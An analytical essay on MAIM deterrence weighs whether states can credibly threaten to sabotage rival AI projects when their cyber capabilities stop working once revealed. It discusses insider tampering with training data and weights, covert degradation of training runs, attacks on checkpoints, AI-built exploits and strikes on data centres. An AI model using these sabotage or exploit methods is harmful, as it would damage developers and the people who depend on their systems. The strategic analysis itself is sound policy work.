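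In an AI race, this year's stakes help predict next year's, whereas Axelrod and Iliev assume they don't, as in the die-roll example. A project that is close to success this year will probably be closer next year, and once it succeeds, sabotage may be too late. Suppose that a state can use a capability only once and is deciding whether to wait a year. With *w* at 0.9, it should wait only if sabotage will be worth at least 1.17 times as much next year for the durable capability, or about 2.8 times as much for the fragile one.

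Even a state with a fragile capability might therefore leave a young project alone, since early sabotage would give the rival years to recover. The pressure to act would be strongest late in the project, when the state no longer expected the stakes to rise much and feared it would soon lose access. A warning then would be especially risky, because the rival might need to keep the saboteur out for only a few more weeks.

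### Footholds that states have left unused

States have often kept access to a rival's systems for years without doing any damage. The Volt Typhoon hackers did so in American networks, and the United States apparently did so in Russia's electricity grid. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that even in Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, a stronger state probed a weaker one cautiously for years and then limited the damage it did.

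Many of these cases are compatible with Axelrod and Iliev's model. If most years are peaceful and a war would raise the stakes enormously, a state should save its access for the war, even if it might lose that access while waiting. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because the attacker may be waiting for something more important.

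A state that is confident it can get back in has no use-or-lose pressure, but it doesn't have much reason to save its access either. If *P* and *S* are equal, attacking now doesn't reduce its future opportunities. So something else must be restraining such a state, and fear of retaliation is an obvious possibility. In the die-roll example, suppose each attack brings retaliation that subtracts 3 from the attacker's gain. The owner of the fragile capability, who previously attacked at any stakes, should now wait for a 4 or higher, just like the owner of the durable capability when there was no retaliation.

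The Tantalus wargame offers some evidence that threats of retaliation can deter hackers. Booth and Reddie found that players planning a cyber operation were as likely to be deterred as players planning a conventional attack. But players made threats much less often when they faced a possible cyber operation, apparently because they saw such operations as inevitable. If governments behave the same way, they may be missing chances to deter sabotage. Deterrence is harder outside the game because a government may not know that anyone is planning to sabotage its project, and a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear.

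States may also have been less restrained than the historical record suggests. If a state secretly sabotages a project and the victim blames its own engineers, as Iran did at first with Stuxnet, outsiders will see only an unused foothold or nothing.

Finally, a foothold is useful for spying. A state worried about a rival's AI project needs to know how far the project has got, and sabotage could end the access it uses to find out. This is a good reason to leave the project alone for years, but a much weaker one once spies report that the project is about to succeed. A long period of restraint is therefore weak evidence of what the state will do at that point.

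## How much of the threat against an AI project can be shown?

A government that has had a foothold in a rival's networks for years must decide what, if anything, to tell the rival about it. Hendrycks and colleagues order the rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder roughly by how violent and visible an attack would be: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. For deterrence, it matters at least as much whether a capability still works after the rival has seen proof of it. In the earlier worked example, disclosure deterred the rival only when *r*, the share of the capability that survived disclosure, was above 0.5.

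### What survives on each rung

Spying on a developer's workplace messages, buildings and staff phones doesn't stop its project, so it deters nobody by itself. But attacks higher on the escalation ladder depend on it, because a saboteur has to know what to attack and whether the project has become dangerous enough to justify an attack. A state that proves its access by quoting a stolen document may lose the source of that information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of a maiming attack lets a state demand inspections, so that it needn't rely on spies alone. MIRI's critique points out that this is circular, because a state that threatens to attack when its rival crosses some line can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without the inspections it is trying to obtain.

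On the next rung, insiders tamper with a model's training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and hackers quietly degrade the training process or make chips fail more often. Revealing these methods weakens them the most. Engineers who learn that someone is corrupting their data can compare it with a clean copy, and a security team that hears about an insider can check who had access. For most of these methods, *r* is probably well below 0.5. Tampered chips may be an exception, since replacing them is slow and expensive.

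Overt cyberattacks, such as shutting down a data centre's cooling or deleting its code, would be obvious once they happened, but they depend on hidden flaws and footholds just as covert sabotage does. The attacker has the same reasons to keep those flaws and footholds secret beforehand. The main difference is that some overt attacks go through power and cooling equipment that owners rarely update, so a little more of the capability might survive disclosure.

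A missile easily passes the test. The rival could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and that an underground site would be prohibitively hard to refit if the project later needed ten times as many chips. MIRI doubts in its critique that missiles or drones could hit enough of a project's hardware to stop it. That may be right, but showing the rival a missile doesn't make the hardware any harder to hit. The rival would mainly doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear-armed state to stop an AI project.

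At the top of the escalation ladder, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, using forces it has shown openly for decades. Knowing more about those forces doesn't help the rival protect its AI project. But carrying out such a threat could turn a dispute about a data centre into a war between great powers.

| Rung | Does it still work after display? | Risk of escalation if used |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Seldom, since the target looks for the source | Low |
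| Covert sabotage | Seldom, unless repair is slow | Low while unnoticed |
| Overt cyberattack | Partly, if it exploits equipment that is hard to change | Moderate |
| Physical strike | Yes | High |
| Wider hostilities | Yes | Highest |

These ratings are judgements, and particular capabilities will differ from them. The two columns go together because quiet attacks work through the rival's own systems without the rival noticing. This makes them less provocative, but it also lets the rival cancel them once it knows about them. A missile doesn't depend on the target's ignorance, but everyone would recognize its strike as an attack.

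A state can threaten several rungs at once. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the rival cancels its project if it sees at least a 40 percent chance of losing it. The state has proved that it has a fragile covert capability, which now has a 16 percent chance of working, and the rival is 90 percent sure that the state would use it. The state's missiles would succeed 90 percent of the time, but the rival sees only a 30 percent chance that the state would launch them. The covert capability alone puts the project at a 14 percent risk, and the missiles alone put it at a 27 percent risk. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 38 percent, which is below the rival's threshold, so it goes ahead.

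If the rival were certain that the state would use its covert capability, the total would rise only to 39 percent. Raising the perceived chance of a missile launch from 30 to 35 percent would bring the total to 41 percent and stop the project. A state in this position gains more by looking reckless than by showing its hacking capability, which is a drawback of the ladder.

MIRI's critique suggests that a state could prove its determination by escalating one step at a time. This seems plausible, but each step also uses up a secret capability, so by the time the rival took the state seriously, the state might have mostly missiles left.

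### Common knowledge and attacks that leave few signs

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This is hard to reconcile with their preference, noted earlier, for cyberattacks that leave few signs. Such attacks cause less diplomatic trouble, but they also give the rival less reason to think anyone is ready to attack.

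A government can deter an AI project while keeping its sabotage methods secret if its policy is common knowledge. Drivers slow down when police announce that they use unmarked cars, even without knowing where the cars are, because they have seen police stop other people and can do little else in response. A government planning an AI project has no comparable record to learn from. In its April 2025 critique, MIRI asked why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Even a successful attack adds nothing to the record if nobody notices it. The government planning the project can also respond to a threat by improving its security instead of slowing down.

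Secrecy also makes misreading more likely. If engineers find an intruder in the power controls of a data centre, their government has to guess whether the intruder wanted to delay one training run or was preparing for war. A published escalation ladder would help only if the government could tell which rung the intrusion was on. The attacker could explain its intent only by admitting to the attack.

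One can still reasonably argue that a state doesn't need to know its rivals' methods to be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival finds the risk unacceptable. If five foreign intelligence services each had an independent 15 percent chance of wrecking a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 56 percent, even if none of them had proved it could.

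The argument weakens if fewer states are capable. With two services instead of five, the combined risk is only 28 percent. The five attempts also wouldn't be fully independent, since the attackers would face the same guards and the same software. Better security works against all of them at once. If it cuts each service's chance of success from 15 to 5 percent, the combined risk from five services falls from 56 to 23 percent.

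Knowing only that such capabilities exist may therefore be enough to make a government cautious and to end a project that was barely worth attempting. It is much less likely to stop a government that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power. With the larger prize in the first section's example, the rival gave up only if it saw a 96 percent chance of sabotage.

### Why sabotage may only delay an AI project

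Even a rival that believed the threat might expect to recover from the sabotage. Abecassis argues in MIRI's critique that sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than prevent its success. Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the partly trained model, and track its performance closely during training. They would have a good chance of noticing interference long before training ended, and could go back to the last checkpoint they trusted.

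Suppose a training run takes 100 days and sabotage starts on day 40. The engineers notice on day 50, spend five days finding the cause, and restart from the checkpoint saved on day 40. The run finishes 15 days late. A saboteur would have to do this seven times to double the length of the run, and the engineers would learn something from each attempt about how the saboteur got in. An attack that nobody noticed until day 100 would waste 60 days of work, but one mild enough to go unnoticed that long might not do much harm.

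Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. This partly answers Abecassis. Close monitoring should catch an attack that makes the model suddenly worse, but it may miss one that damages an ability the engineers aren't measuring. Neither side offers measurements of how often developers would notice. A saboteur might also attack the checkpoints, though a single offline copy could be enough to recover from that.

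Destroying enough of the equipment is hard. Stuxnet probably damaged about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis argues that an attack on AI hardware would have to reach machines of different makes, perhaps run by different organisations, and that the owners could interrupt it by turning off the power.

AI projects also change their equipment quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues note, in discussing how to prevent smuggling, that rapid advances lead owners to replace their chips and that new generations can have better security features. This shortens the life of what otherwise looked like the most durable means of attack, because a compromised component is useful to a saboteur only until the project replaces it. Knowledge of how one data centre works may not carry over to the next. New equipment has new flaws, but the saboteur has to find them and get access again.

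In the tabletop exercises mentioned earlier, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but stopped neither. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or physical strikes could halt AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was limited. Such games also depend heavily on what their organisers assume sabotage can do, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

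The threat of delay can deter a rival if the delay would destroy enough of the project's value. In the earlier example, the project costs 60 and is worth 100. If sabotage would delay it only enough to lose 20 percent of its value, the rival still expects to gain 20 and proceeds. The delay would have to destroy more than 40 percent of the value to deter the rival. In a very close race, a delay of a few months might do that, because another state would finish first. But then the deterring state is using sabotage to win the race, and its rival has a strong reason to do the same.

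Timing is also a difficulty. MIRI's critique quotes Hendrycks as saying that the most dangerous stage, when thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, would probably last months and give rivals time to disrupt it. Abecassis replies that this stage could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. A state that acted earlier would have more time, but its rival could more easily make up each delay.

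Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need to include threats against assets unrelated to AI to be strong enough to deter. Such threats are the easiest to show but also the most dangerous to carry out.

### AI that finds software flaws

The earlier figures on how long exploits last date from when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it initially withheld from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

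The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and had each copy concentrate on a different file. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which testing tools and human reviewers had missed.

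A state choosing exploits to save for a decade would look for flaws like these, which experts had missed through years of scrutiny. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether any of them were in a stockpile.

The number of software flaws discovered by AI has risen very quickly. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports from most of 2025 counted them in single or double digits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing then gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to defend their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Google found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Kovacs, *Google*, 2026), and a saboteur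 would most want to keep flaws of that kind.

An exploit keeps working until someone fixes the flaw it uses, and fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November the count included 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted a count from May of 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 percent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

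Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the headline count in these records showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but the detailed list showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent.

The same check found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that different people and AI systems are finding the same flaws, which could shorten the shelf life of a secret exploit. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, gives the example of a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The owner of a secret exploit needs to assume that nobody else has spotted the flaw, but The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*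 cites the researcher Himanshu Anand, who says that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume this.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on large companies. It compares 13 companies and organisations in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the project's AI model. The Glasswing group more than doubled its disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms. Its average member went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32. The group fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries apparently did not overwhelm it.

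If AI were already depleting attackers' stockpiles of zero-days, attackers should have used fewer of them against this group's products. Mosk found no significant change in the number used, about four a month. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because the group disclosed so many flaws that attackers weren't using.

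Mosk thinks it is too early to expect a clear drop. Before the project began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With only four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect. The data include only exploits that attackers used and somebody noticed, so they also can't show what has happened to the ones states are saving.

Revealing an exploit doesn't always make it useless at once, either. Mosk cites research showing that after someone detects an attack using a zero-day, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34. A state that revealed an exploit might still be able to use it for a week or two, unless the target switched off the affected feature.

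### Cheaper exploits, and who has the best tools

AI also helps attackers replace the exploits they lose. A security patch changes the faulty code, so a skilled reader can use it to find the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the first demonstration of a Windows attack took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours. The human researchers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit, though for flaws that nobody had patched.

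An AI project that installs patches promptly can block most such attacks, but not if its supplier publishes the corrected code before releasing the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that users could not yet install.

Mythos Preview can exploit zero-days too. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In a test on flaws in an older version of Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model produced two in several hundred attempts.

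Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against treating every software flaw as a weapon. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues argue that buyers pay such prices for exclusive attacks that work reliably and stay hidden, not for a way to crash a program. The AI model Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for one flaw in software that separates users who share a cloud computer.

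An attacker also needs access to the target and knowledge of it. AI may help with both. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* includes the argument that AI can now assist with every step of an offensive operation. In British government tests that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. But that network lacked the active defenders that a state's most important AI project would have.

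Several writers expect governments' existing stockpiles of exploits to shrink. Ofonagoro (2026) raises this possibility in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, and Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the United States needs to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive use. The Cipher Brief predicts that companies will find and patch the flaws behind exploits that states have held for years, and that AI-made exploits will then replace the old ones.

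In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner who expects to lose an exploit sooner should use it at lower stakes. A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, gives some reasons why this might not happen. AI may find different flaws from the ones agencies value most, and an agency that expects to have similar AI soon may care less about its old stock. The second reason seems strong for an agency that already has good access to its target. If an agency would need months to regain access, an easily found new exploit won't do much to reduce the pressure to use the old one early.

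The project under threat may have the best tools. The original Glasswing group included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, which between them make leading AI models and the chips and data centres those models need. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of building exploits, while the strongest public model from OpenAI, another American developer, scored 40.7. A Chinese agency looking for flaws in an American AI project that spring would probably have had a weaker model than the defenders.

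This complicates MAIM, which depends on trailing states being able to threaten the leader. A project nearing superintelligence should also become very good at finding its own weaknesses, just when its rivals most want to stop it. Its lead in finding flaws may be brief, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the time before downloadable models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare, which implies that attackers will eventually have similar tools. Being better at finding flaws also does little to stop a recruited insider and nothing to stop a missile.

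The evidence so far suggests that exploits are turning over faster. Defenders find flaws sooner and attackers can build exploits more quickly, but nobody has shown that attackers have fewer working exploits than before. Exploits probably now stop working sooner in software whose makers diligently search for flaws and patch them, which is the software a well-run AI project would prefer to use. A state that relies on a few saved exploits is therefore worse off than it was in 2025, but one that can keep making new ones may be better off.

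The ability to make new exploits is also easier to show than an exploit itself. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding before it reveals the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash or find a different document that produces the same one. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Its list had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

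A state could post hashes of its exploits, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and reveal each exploit after a patch had ended its usefulness. A rival could then verify that the state had held those exploits, and would have some reason to think that the remaining hashes stood for others that still worked. But a bluffer could post hashes of meaningless text and never reveal them. Anthropic deals with this by promising to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it to the software's maker. A state that kept to such a deadline would give up the exploits it most wanted to save. Even if the list were honest, the rival couldn't tell from it whether the state had a way into the rival's AI project.

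## Can AI deterrence be built on something that can be shown?

The published debate over MAIM has mostly been about whether sabotage would work, whether anyone would dare attempt it, and whether it would start a war. Three critiques, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Mazarr's essay and Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), don't discuss what happens to a sabotage capability once its target learns about it. Neither does Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply to critics. But the answer affects the strength of many arguments on both sides.

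### What the critics doubt

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a line. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would very probably get through. Nuclear weapons also stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage fails four of these conditions and may fail the other three.

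They point out that nobody has tried such attacks on AI projects. Owners could rebuild a wrecked data centre, move the training to another site, spread it over several sites or put it underground. The United States might also mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney notes in a separate review that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

When a sabotage capability depends on secrecy, proving that the threat is real makes the attack less likely to succeed. Doubts about whether the attack would work are therefore closely connected to doubts about whether the threat is a bluff, though Wildeford and Delaney treat them as separate problems.

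Mazarr restates several objections from an earlier essay by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also prevent the attack meant to stop it. The three feared that the two sides, anxiously watching each other, would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

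The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to missiles. One tampered software update might reach many buildings, so a saboteur doesn't have to hit each one. But the saboteur can't expect the update to keep working after showing it to the rival. If Rehman and colleagues are right about missiles, the threats a state can display are too weak to stop a large AI programme, and it has to hide any that might be strong enough.

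### How well the replies survive

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This addresses some of these doubts but makes the disclosure problem worse. A state that threatens retaliation can choose among many targets, but a state that threatens to stop an AI project needs a capability that works against that project before it finishes. The project's owner therefore knows what to protect.

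The comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme has a similar weakness. The case shows that states are willing to attack projects they fear. But Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, so the case is poor evidence that expecting sabotage makes a government stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can be vague and still deter. Their examples are American hints at a nuclear response to cyberattacks and laws that use words such as "reasonable" without defining them. As with NATO's missiles in Delaney's example, people are unsure exactly which acts would bring a response, but they know that the means to respond exist.

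When other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Suppose that a state has two independent ways into a project, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping it, for a combined chance of 75 percent. It uses one for a small warning attack. The rival takes the state seriously and correctly guesses that the state has another way in, but also tightens security, which cuts the second way's chance of working to 20 percent. In the earlier example, the rival stopped only if it saw at least a 40 percent risk, so here it continues. If the second way in went through hardware that the rival couldn't soon replace, and kept its 50 percent chance, the same warning would have led the rival to stop. Early attacks can therefore work as warnings, but only for a state with another way in that stays effective after the rival tightens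 security.

The argument that hardening is a cost to the rival works best for a state that is bluffing. In the earlier example, general security added 15 to the cost of a 60 project. At the same rate of spending, that would add six months to a two-year project. If the rival was suspicious enough to pay for the security, a state with no sabotage capability would gain those six months without giving anything up, while a state with a real capability would lose most of that capability.

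Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions. The refusal may be evidence of hostility, but the hardening is only weak evidence, because any sensible developer wants to keep out criminals and spies. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is planning a bid for dominance. If 95 percent of such rivals and 80 percent of harmless ones would harden their projects, hardening should raise the state's estimate only to about 34 percent.

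MAIM may be useful even if it deters no one. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, and a series of secret attacks might achieve some of that delay. Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances includes actual attacks as well as threats. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, which multiply to about 25 percent. Secrecy makes the threats harder to believe but doesn't weaken the attacks in the same way, so most of the 25 percent could come from cases where deterrence had already failed.

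### Making the threat visible

A state could instead base its threat on something both sides can see. It could try this in at least four ways, and the rival can respond to each.

| Approach | What the rival can see | How the rival could escape it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt strikes | Missiles and drones | Disperse, bury or defend its sites | Risk of war |
| Agreement not to harden | The protections that both sides have given up | Patch software in secret | Criminals can use the same gaps |
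| Shared off-switch | The switch | Remove it, or build an undeclared site | Either side can misuse it |
| Inspections | How closely the other side is watching | Hide work elsewhere, or refuse entry | Inspectors learn secrets |

### Strikes on data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure (computing that companies rent over the internet) and says it was very probably deliberate. It is less clear whether Iran targeted a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. According to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026), Amazon said that a drone had struck close by, while an Iranian news agency said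 that Iran had aimed at the site. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

The attackers didn't need a hidden flaw. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres have fences and cameras to stop people on the ground, but their cooling units and generators are exposed to attack from the air. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline.

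The damage also lasted much longer than the 15 days the developer lost in the earlier example of tampering with a training run. In September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon was still repairing the sites and told customers to move their data to other regions, without saying when service would return (Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Cruise missiles had hit the Bahrain site again in the meantime.

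This is strong evidence that a data centre is easy to damage and slow to repair, but weaker evidence of how such attacks would affect an AI project. Many cloud customers could move their work to another region, but a developer that needed all the chips in one building for a single training run would find that much harder. Iran also wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. RUSI suggests it wanted to hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, send a message to supporters of the American military, and disrupt daily life. Iran was already under heavy bombing when it attacked two countries without nuclear weapons. China or the United States would have far more to lose by attacking the other.

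In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening another target, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video showed a map of the site, whose location was not public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran could reveal this intelligence fairly safely because the builders couldn't move a half-finished building.

The owners still responded. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says officials are revising plans for the five-gigawatt project that includes Stargate UAE. They had intended to build a single ten-square-mile campus, but will now probably spread most of it over several locations. They are also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains, blast-resistant concrete and systems to shoot down drones.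 The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going to plan.

So even an overt threat loses some of its force when the target has time to rebuild. But rebuilding takes longer and costs more than patching software, which a developer can do in a day, and the Emiratis can only move the parts they haven't built yet. Dispersal could eventually help a great deal. If a project could finish at any one of ten sites, and an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all ten would be only 35 percent. But a developer that spread its chips so widely might train its models more slowly, and none of the reports gives the cost of the Emirati changes.

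States may have to rely more on missiles as cyber defences improve. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI developers secured their systems well enough to keep hackers out, their rivals would have only missile threats left. Fearon writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that if very advanced AI greatly improved hacking, it would presumably improve defence too, perhaps enough to find and disable all of an opponent's exploits. A state that lost its exploits this way could still make a visible threat, but only of something close to war. Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of escalation might then deter the attacker. They note that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer even a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

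### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

States could keep quieter forms of sabotage possible by agreeing not to defend against them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Wildeford and Delaney mention making AI "intentionally vulnerable to attack" as one way to uphold MAIM, and a reader's comment on their article suggests that states might agree to keep computing power centralised for the same reason. Delaney describes two policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. The United States could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also decide not to pursue the top level of RAND's five-level security scale, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

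In principle this solves the disclosure problem. In the earlier worked example, a rival that couldn't repair the flaw would face the full 80 percent chance of sabotage and cancel its project.

Agreements not to harden against sabotage would be difficult to verify. Satellite images can show whether a data centre is above ground and has air defences around it, but not whether an engineer has patched a server. To find out if a particular flaw was still there, the other state would have to name it or try it. The owner could also leave the flaw in place but add an alarm or keep a spare copy of the model elsewhere. The agreements would therefore be easier to enforce for buildings than for software, where secrecy matters more.

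Security gaps that let foreign intelligence services sabotage an AI project would also let in other people. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that under a regime of mutual sabotage, security would have to keep thieves out yet let rival states in. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who could steal a model through the same gaps. A security team can try to stop ordinary criminals but not the best spies. That only works if the spies are much more skilled, and AI hacking tools are likely to reduce that difference.

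Suppose weaker security raises a rival state's chance of getting in from 20 to 80 percent, and the yearly chance of theft by each of ten criminal groups from 1 to 5 percent. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them steals the model within a year rises from about 10 to 40 percent. For a model that could help design a biological weapon, that would be a very large added risk to accept for the sake of deterrence.

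The rival state could also steal the model, since an intruder who can corrupt it can often copy it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is also a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be true, but the risk of theft gives the leading state another reason to patch its systems.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same book as Fearon, doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough. Its AI industry is large, has a lot of duplicate equipment, and is mostly privately owned. Mueller also points out that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent bad behaviour.

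### A switch that both sides hold

A shared off switch would replace the saboteur's secret access with access that both governments had agreed to. Barnett and Scher use "off switch" broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI development. A narrower version could be a lock on every AI chip that lets it run only with a current permit signed by both governments. Each permit would expire after a week, so either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign.

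Such a switch would keep working after the rival knew about it. It would also be much less destructive than a missile, and leave no doubt about who had used it. But it would cover only the chips that each government had declared. Suppose the switch works 95 percent of the time, and there is a 30 percent chance that the rival could finish its project at a secret site. The switch would then have about a 67 percent chance of stopping the project. That is enough to deter the rival in the earlier example, who needed only a 40 percent chance of failure to be deterred, but not a rival who expects such a large prize that only a 96 percent chance of failure would stop it.

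A rival's engineers might also learn how to remove the locks. The other government would need to notice this in time to act, so the switch would depend on inspections.

A government could show its rival the switch without making it useless, but could probably use it only once. If it cut off the rival's data centres during a trade dispute, the rival would surely replace the locked chips, or find a way round the locks, before relying on those data centres again. The prospect of losing the switch might discourage frivolous use. But the more a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces came to depend on AI, the more damage the switch could do, and the less willing that country would be to install it. Anyone who stole the signing keys could cause similar damage.

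### Letting inspectors in

Inspections would show states how far a rival's project had got, which they now try to learn by spying. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. A state that got reliable information this way would need fewer hidden footholds just to watch its rival.

Arnold explains why monitoring AI progress is difficult. Counting chips and data centres is an imperfect measure, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same equipment, and inspectors could miss an important new method. In January 2025, American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained relatively cheaply. Progress could also take place in many laboratories at once. And a state that spies on a project to judge the danger can use what it learns to speed up its own project.

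Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed a chapter to the book, warn that inspections intrusive enough to be useful could expose a country's algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. That exposure could make a rival's threat of sabotage easier to believe, even if the rival revealed no exploit. A government that had watched foreign inspectors walk through its cooling plant would know that its rival understood the layout. But it would also have good reason to change the layout or refuse the next visit.

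### Giving up the threat

Several writers at RAND would rather prevent attacks on AI projects than threaten to carry them out. Mueller describes three approaches: protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks them, and reassuring rivals so they have less reason to attack.

Protection largely avoids the secrecy problem. A good backup limits the damage from an attack even if the attacker doubted it existed. The owner can also advertise some kinds of protection, such as spare data centres, without making them useless. The main disadvantage is that the owner has to pay in advance and cover many weak points, because an attacker will look for any left unprotected.

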